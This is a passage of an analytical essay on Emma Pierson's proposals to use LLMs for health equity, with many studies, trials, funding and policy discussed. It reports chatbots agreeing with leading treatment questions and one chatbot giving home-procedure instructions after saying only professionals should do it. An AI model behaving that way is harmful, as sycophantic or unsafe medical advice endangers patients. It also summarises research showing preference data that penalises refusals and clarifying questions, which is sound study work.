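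Real users leave things out too. Agrawal, one of Pierson's co-authors, helped to collect about 11,000 English-language health conversations from public chatbot datasets. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) report in *What's Up, Doc?* that 55% of them contained only one message from the user, so those users never added anything they had left out. In one longer conversation, a patient asked how to lower a lab value and only afterwards mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and not something to act on. Paruchuri and colleagues cite *MediQ* (2024), which Pierson and Koh helped to write, as evidence that models can do considerably worse with incomplete information.

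About 23% of messages about treatment also contained leading questions, such as whether a particular drug would work for the user's condition. Such questions are risky because LLMs tend to agree with the user. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these questions, and both judged the treatment inappropriate in 18. When one parent wanted to carry out a medical procedure on a child at home, the chatbot replied that only professionals should do it, but then gave instructions. The researchers mostly studied the users' messages because many of the chatbots' answers came from outdated models.

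Better design may solve some of these problems. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App. Some participants prepared for a doctor's appointment with an ordinary chatbot, and others with one of two versions designed to guide them through the preparation. People who used the guided versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive and equally safe. Helping patients prepare for appointments is the supplementary role that Pierson and her co-authors have in mind. But every group used a chatbot, so the experiment didn't test whether using one is better than using none.

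People must also keep using a tool that is meant to help over several weeks. Klapow, Zinser and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot-based health interventions in low- and middle-income countries*, followed 1,293 caregivers in Jamaica, Malaysia and the Philippines who signed up for a five-week parenting course delivered by chatbot. Almost 94% completed less than a quarter of it. Some complained that the chatbot only understood replies that used the exact words it expected, which an LLM would probably fix. Others were too busy, a problem that a more fluent chatbot wouldn't solve.

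### Do underserved groups gain as much?

Two large field trials bear on this question, but only one of them put the LLM in patients' hands.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested GPT-4o as an aid for clinicians in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, the clinics serve people of all income levels, including many from informal settlements. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the LLM. It checked what the officer typed into the record and showed the officer, but not the patient, a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

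Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the LLM (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. Officers with the LLM wrote better notes and treatment plans, and the LLM cost about four US cents per patient.

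Kenyan family physicians reviewed the LLM's advice in 1,000 cases with a red signal and rated 92% of it as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. But the officers followed it fully in fewer than 20% of the cases.

Agweyu and colleagues compared results by age, type of illness and time of visit, but not by income, so their trial can't show whether poorer patients gained as much as richer ones. This omission would matter less if the LLM had clearly improved care, because better care in clinics like these would help narrow the gap in care between Kenya and countries with more doctors.

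In China, patients used the LLM themselves. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, built a chatbot on GPT-4o mini with help from patients, caregivers and health workers. They tested it with 2,113 people in 11 provinces, about 59% of them rural. Everyone used the chatbot, but half also got short training videos on how to talk to it. Reviewers then read the conversations and rated how aware people were of their health needs. The trained group scored 2.95 out of 5, and the others scored 2.34.

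The training raised rural users' scores by 0.53 and urban users' by 0.73. Li and colleagues say the two groups' awareness converged, but that is possible only if rural users started ahead. People aged 40 and over gained twice as much as younger people. Trained and untrained participants rated their own awareness almost the same, which is a reason for caution about studies that ask people how well prepared they feel.

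The trial had no group receiving ordinary care, because doctors were scarce and reluctant to have their consultations recorded. It therefore measured the value of the training rather than of the chatbot. Weak connections also limited access. In an early pilot, only 4 of 10 users in mountainous areas completed a consultation before engineers adapted the chatbot. The chatbot can process speech in more than 200 Chinese dialects but covers some regional variants poorly, which may disadvantage rural and ethnic minority users.

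Price can also make access unequal. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, argue that paid subscriptions create a "digital inverse care law", in which people with the greatest health needs get the weakest tools. They don't measure this effect, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that ChatGPT's smaller "mini" models gave high-risk responses more often than the full-sized versions. If people on free plans get the smaller models more often, they also get riskier advice.

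Safety tests can miss differences between the free and paid versions of a chatbot. *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026) compared three chatbots, using paid plans for ChatGPT and Gemini but not for the Chinese chatbot Doubao. A more useful test for equity would put the same questions to the free and paid versions of each chatbot.

### Matching patients to clinical trials

Clinical trials often have complicated eligibility criteria that patients struggle to understand and that can unintentionally exclude particular groups. Researchers then learn less about how treatments work in those groups. In the preprint, Pierson and colleagues suggest that LLMs could help trial staff find eligible patients from underrepresented groups, tell patients directly about trials they could join, and show researchers how changing the criteria would affect who is eligible. They propose similar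 tools for jobs and housing, where overly strict or confusing requirements can also exclude suitable people.

Finding patients for trials is the most developed of these ideas. A system searches a patient's record for passages relevant to a trial's criteria, judges whether the patient meets each criterion, and combines the judgments into a list of candidates for staff to check. Researchers compare these systems with human experts. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, for example, two oncologists independently judged each patient-trial pair, and a third settled disagreements.

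Unlu and colleagues built RECTIFIER, a system based on GPT-4, and tested it on criteria for a heart failure trial. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* gives its accuracy as 97.9% to 100% across 13 criteria, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained staff. But a system that judged each of 13 criteria correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 13 right for only 77% of patients (0.98¹³).

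Unlu and colleagues then compared RECTIFIER with manual screening in a randomized trial published in JAMA in 2025. Staff who used the LLM identified eligible patients faster and enrolled more of them.

Enrolling patients faster doesn't necessarily make a trial more diverse. Suppose a hospital has 100 eligible patients, 20 of them Black, and staff working by hand find half of each group. They find 50 patients, of whom 10 (20%) are Black. An LLM that finds 90% of the other patients but only 80% of the Black patients would find 88, of whom 16 (18%) are Black. More Black patients would get the chance to join, but they would make up a smaller share of the trial.

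An error gap of that size is plausible. Ji and colleagues tested how GPT-4, Gemini and Claude responded to details such as a patient's race, income or housing status when these were irrelevant to the task. According to Artsi and colleagues' summary, accuracy at matching patients to trials fell by up to 10 percentage points for underrepresented groups. GPT-4 was the most consistent but still showed mild bias. Ji and colleagues also built a tool that separates such details from the information the task requires, which narrowed the gaps without lowering overall accuracy.

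Even an unbiased system can only find people whose records it can search. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have no record at the hospital running the trial, or one too incomplete to show that they qualify. Telling patients about trials directly could reach some of these people, but they would have to describe their medical history to a chatbot. Bean and colleagues' participants often left out important details even when they had a written description to work from.

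Changing a trial's eligibility criteria could open it to people who don't currently qualify, which better searching can't do. The preprint's source on trial matching is a 2021 study in Nature by Liu and colleagues, which didn't use an LLM. They used health records to simulate how lung cancer trials would have turned out under different criteria. They found that many common exclusions made little difference to the measured benefit of treatment, and that relaxing the criteria enlarged the pool of eligible patients. An LLM could help by turning written criteria and notes into data for this kind of analysis, but researchers would still need patients' outcomes to judge which exclusions they can safely drop. A larger pool would be more diverse only if the old criteria had excluded underrepresented groups more often than others.

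## The policy recommendations and Pierson's position on AI harms

The people who most need health chatbots and trial-matching systems often can't pay for them. Pierson and colleagues therefore end the 2023 preprint by recommending that governments fund equity-promoting uses of LLMs, help make their deployment safe and fair, and combine them with measures that don't involve AI.

The most detailed recommendation is on deployment. Pierson and her co-authors want public funding for research on bias and false answers, and for open-source models that researchers have vetted and that a few powerful companies don't control. They want public education about what LLMs can and can't do, so that people are equally aware of the tools. They also want tests that use real questions from underserved patients, cover several languages and check for stereotypes. They think patients and nurses, not only doctors,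 should help decide how these tests measure success. In *AI in Health Care* (2026), a podcast episode from the US health policy organization KFF, the physician Uché Blackstock argues more broadly that communities should help govern the AI tools built for them, alongside regulators and review boards.

*Using large language models to promote health equity*, the 2025 version, makes incentives its main recommendation and presents testing as something research funding could pay for. It still calls LLMs "one tool in the toolbox", but it drops open-source models, public education, and any mention of Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programs that mainly cover older people and people on low incomes.

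### Why the market may not pay

Pierson and her co-authors write in the preprint that markets alone "will not adequately reward" tools for underserved people. By 2025 they say only that markets are unlikely to do so. They don't explain why, but the usual economic argument is that a company's income depends on what its customers can pay, however much they need the product.

Suppose a chatbot costs $400,000 to build and test, and gives each of 10,000 patients a health benefit worth $100, for a total of $1 million. If the patients can pay $60 each, a company will take in $600,000, so it will build the chatbot. If they can pay only $5 each, the company would take in $50,000, so it won't build the chatbot, even though the patients would benefit just as much.

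Pierson and her co-authors propose three ways to close that gap. A research grant could cover the cost of building and testing the tool, a public agency could commit to buying it, or health insurers could reimburse its use. In this example, a reimbursement of $45 per patient would be enough. The preprint suggests clarifying how Medicare and Medicaid will pay for health chatbots.

Some evidence supports the premise. Duff-Brown (2026) reports in *SHP Launches Podcast on Questions Reshaping Health Policy* that the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello finds that AI scribes, which write up consultations, and billing tools have spread faster than clinical AI. So health companies seem to favor AI that saves them time or brings in revenue. But that doesn't show that they neglect poor patients in particular, since clinical AI has lagged for everyone.

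Companies have also made general chatbots available to many people in poorer countries without any subsidy. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied chats from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who were already asking ChatGPT about their health. These users lacked a tool designed and tested for people like them. The case for public money is therefore stronger for testing, local languages and work with clinics than for basic access to an LLM.

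### What has happened to public funding

In the United States, all three levers look different than they did in 2023. Pierson and her co-authors recommended research funding for health equity in 2025. That year the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, cancelled hundreds of grants, including some for research on health disparities, as part of the Trump administration's campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (August 2025), the Supreme Court let the cancellations go ahead while the lawsuit continued, because a majority thought that claims over the money probably belonged in a different court.

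In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order that allows federal agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order describes DEI as one of the most destructive ideologies in AI, and its definition of DEI includes the concepts of "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism".

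These concepts are close to what Pierson and her co-authors want LLMs to detect in medical notes. The order's literal text doesn't forbid this. A researcher at a veterans' hospital who asks a general-purpose LLM to find stigmatizing language has prompted the judgment herself. A company that fine-tunes a model to detect such language is in a weaker position, because it has built in a view of which words are stigmatizing. It could disclose how the model works, which counts as a form of compliance under the order. But if an agency ended the contract for noncompliance, the company would have to pay to remove the system, and some companies may decide the sale isn't worth the risk. A chatbot that explains benefits in Spanish seems much safer. The order doesn't restrict what private hospitals buy.

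Insurance payment is harder to get right than the preprint suggests. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, warn that AI could make care much more expensive without making it better. They blame weak incentives to test how AI performs in practice, and gaps in reimbursement that lead companies to set prices to suit their own finances. Clearer payment rules could make this worse if they reward the wrong thing. A fee per message, for example, would reward companies whose chatbots keep patients talking.

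Paying for results avoids that problem. In December 2025 the federal agency that runs Medicare announced ACCESS, a ten-year test of paying for technology-supported care of chronic conditions based on patients' outcomes. But ACCESS is a Medicare program, and poor people under 65 are more likely to depend on Medicaid.

Outside the United States, foundations have provided some of the money. Fortune (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI have committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) announces $60 million from the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome for locally led evaluations of health AI in low- and middle-income countries. That is close to the preprint's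 second recommendation, although the money comes from private donors and the governments are outside the United States.

### Do these projects distract from the causes of ill health?

The most serious objection to the program is that poor health has causes an LLM can't address, and that a fashionable technology can draw attention away from them. In August 2023 the Gates Foundation announced $5 million for 48 LLM projects in low- and middle-income countries. In a BMJ Global Health editorial, *The Gates Foundation's new AI initiative*, Shaffer, Alenichev and Faure (2023) call this the latest in a long line of "magic bullet" solutions to problems with historical and political roots. They expect LLMs to do far more harm than good if funders impose them without restraint on fragile health systems. They accept that new tools have often improved life, but say the benefits went to people who had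 access to the tools and control over them.

A later paper, *Structural Barriers and the Future of AI in Global Health*, makes a related argument from the history of medicine. Doctors have long known how to prevent or treat many diseases of poverty, but people still die of them because governments lack the will, the money or the institutions to deliver care. Weak health systems kept antibiotics from benefiting everyone equally, and they may do the same with AI. The argument especially weakens the case for health chatbots, since a patient who learns from one that she needs insulin is no better off if she can't buy it.

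Results from Kenya show how hard it is to settle the question. *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health*, which is critical of optimism about AI, cites a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits in which an AI assistant for clinicians reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. Yet the randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues didn't establish that such a tool made treatment fail less often. Structural barriers could explain the difference if patients got the right prescription but couldn't afford it. But clinicians in the trial ignored much of the tool's advice, and treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in each group, which left little room for improvement.

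Pierson and colleagues cite the editorial by Shaffer and colleagues and concede much of its argument. They say health inequity has social, economic and environmental causes that have no simple technical fix, and that policymakers should pair LLMs with other measures. They add that LLMs can help expose these causes. For example, a chatbot could ask patients what prevents them from getting health information, and the answers could suggest targets for non-AI measures. If many patients said the clinic closes before they finish work, a health department could extend the clinic's hours.

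This is a sensible use of a chatbot but only a partial answer. The chatbot would collect reports only from people who use it, missing those without a phone or a connection. Health departments already know about many of the barriers. They may leave a clinic closed in the evening because they can't pay the staff, and more complaints won't change that. The proposal would be stronger if a funder had to set aside money to remove the barriers that patients report.

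The reply also leaves open whether LLM projects take money from better uses. In the Kenyan trial, the LLM cost about four US cents per patient, or $40,000 for a million patients, which wouldn't buy much conventional care. The Rwandan project, by contrast, has $50 million for 1,000 clinics, an average of $50,000 each, though part of that is technology and technical support that couldn't be spent on nurses or medicines. Nobody has measured how much political attention such projects divert.

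The objection is weaker against the other uses. A database of police misconduct or evictions can be used to study structural causes, and critics of those causes may need the data to make their case. But the authors weakened their answer in the 2025 article by dropping the chatbot that records barriers and the call to pair LLMs with non-AI measures. They kept the warning against "magic bullet" thinking and the statement that LLMs are no panacea, but neither is a recommendation policymakers can act on.

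### Pierson's own position on harms

In her interview with AI2050, Pierson says that people who care about equity should think about the "entire pipeline", starting with what they will use AI for. Her example is an insurance company that denies claims in bulk. She says that making an AI program write slightly fairer notes with those denials "is never going to be intrinsically equity-enhancing". Clearer and fairer notes might still help some patients appeal.

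Pierson describes her motives in less political terms than this example might suggest. She says her interest in equity came from a statistician's desire to "chase signals in the data", because race, age, gender and income produce big signals. In much of her own research, she looks for harm done by human institutions. After the study of police stops, she and her colleagues used dashcam images to map where police were concentrated in New York City, information that police have often been unwilling to release. Public defenders were interested in the map.

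Pierson also studies how AI systems go wrong. Companies train chatbots partly on human feedback, in which people choose the better of two answers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which Pierson co-wrote, presents a way to find out what a model could learn from those choices. The method first converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then breaks the difference between the two answers into a few features, and an LLM describes each feature in words, such as "refuses user's request". Finally, a statistical model estimates how strongly each feature predicts people's choices, after adjusting for length.

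The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. On LMArena, a website where the public votes on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning answers often contained unsafe material. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and retrained a small reward model, which scores answers and can guide a chatbot's training. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities didn't suffer. This was a large gain from a small change, but the model still got most of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers didn't train a full chatbot this way.

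Movva and colleagues also found that people in the HH-RLHF dataset preferred direct advice to clarifying questions and marked answers down for expressing uncertainty. A model trained on these preferences could learn not to ask clarifying questions. This may matter for medical chatbots because Bean and colleagues found that patients often leave out important symptoms, and a chatbot that doesn't ask about them would be more likely to give bad advice. Movva and colleagues didn't test medical advice, so this connection is only plausible.

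In July 2025 Pierson and 19 other researchers, including her co-author Jurafsky, also published recommendations on AI policy. They want developers to test models before release and tell the public more about their safety practices, and governments to monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. Pierson evidently thinks such efforts to find and prevent harm are just as necessary when researchers also look for good uses.

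Obermeyer, another co-author, has a similar mix of concerns. In 2019 he, Mullainathan and two colleagues showed that a widely used algorithm underestimated the health needs of Black patients. It used the predicted cost of care as a measure of need, although hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Reducing the bias meant changing what the algorithm predicted, from cost to illness. In the Timmerman Report's *Lessons For Biopharma from a Healthcare AI Pioneer* (2023), Obermeyer complained of "a certain lack of ambition" in how people applied AI, and feared that it would merely optimize a bad system built around billing. He has also kept working on bias. In June 2026 he was the guest on KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, which discusses how far the industry has come since the 2019 study.

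Other researchers put the evaluation of harms first. Stephen Pfohl and colleagues, mostly at Google, published *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases in large language models* in 2024. They wrote medical questions designed to provoke biased answers, put them to Google's Med-PaLM 2, and had physicians, health equity experts and members of the public rate the answers. They see such testing as a step toward LLMs that promote equity, but acknowledge that it can't show whether deploying a model makes health outcomes fairer. Pierson and her co-authors ask for much the same testing in their second recommendation, so the disagreement is mostly about where to start. There is a good case for starting with the tests when a chatbot gives medical advice, because a dangerous answer can hurt someone right away, while starting with the purpose carries less risk for a database that researchers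 check before publishing it.

Neither version of the equity paper discusses catastrophic risks from AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems. In the 2025 policy recommendations, Pierson and the other signatories draw on an international scientific report to list loss of control among risks for which the evidence was partial but possibly growing, and on which experts disagreed. They urge governments to gather better evidence and not to use uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Pierson is also affiliated with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on keeping advanced AI under human control. Her funders include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on catastrophic risk. These ties don't show how likely she thinks such a catastrophe is.
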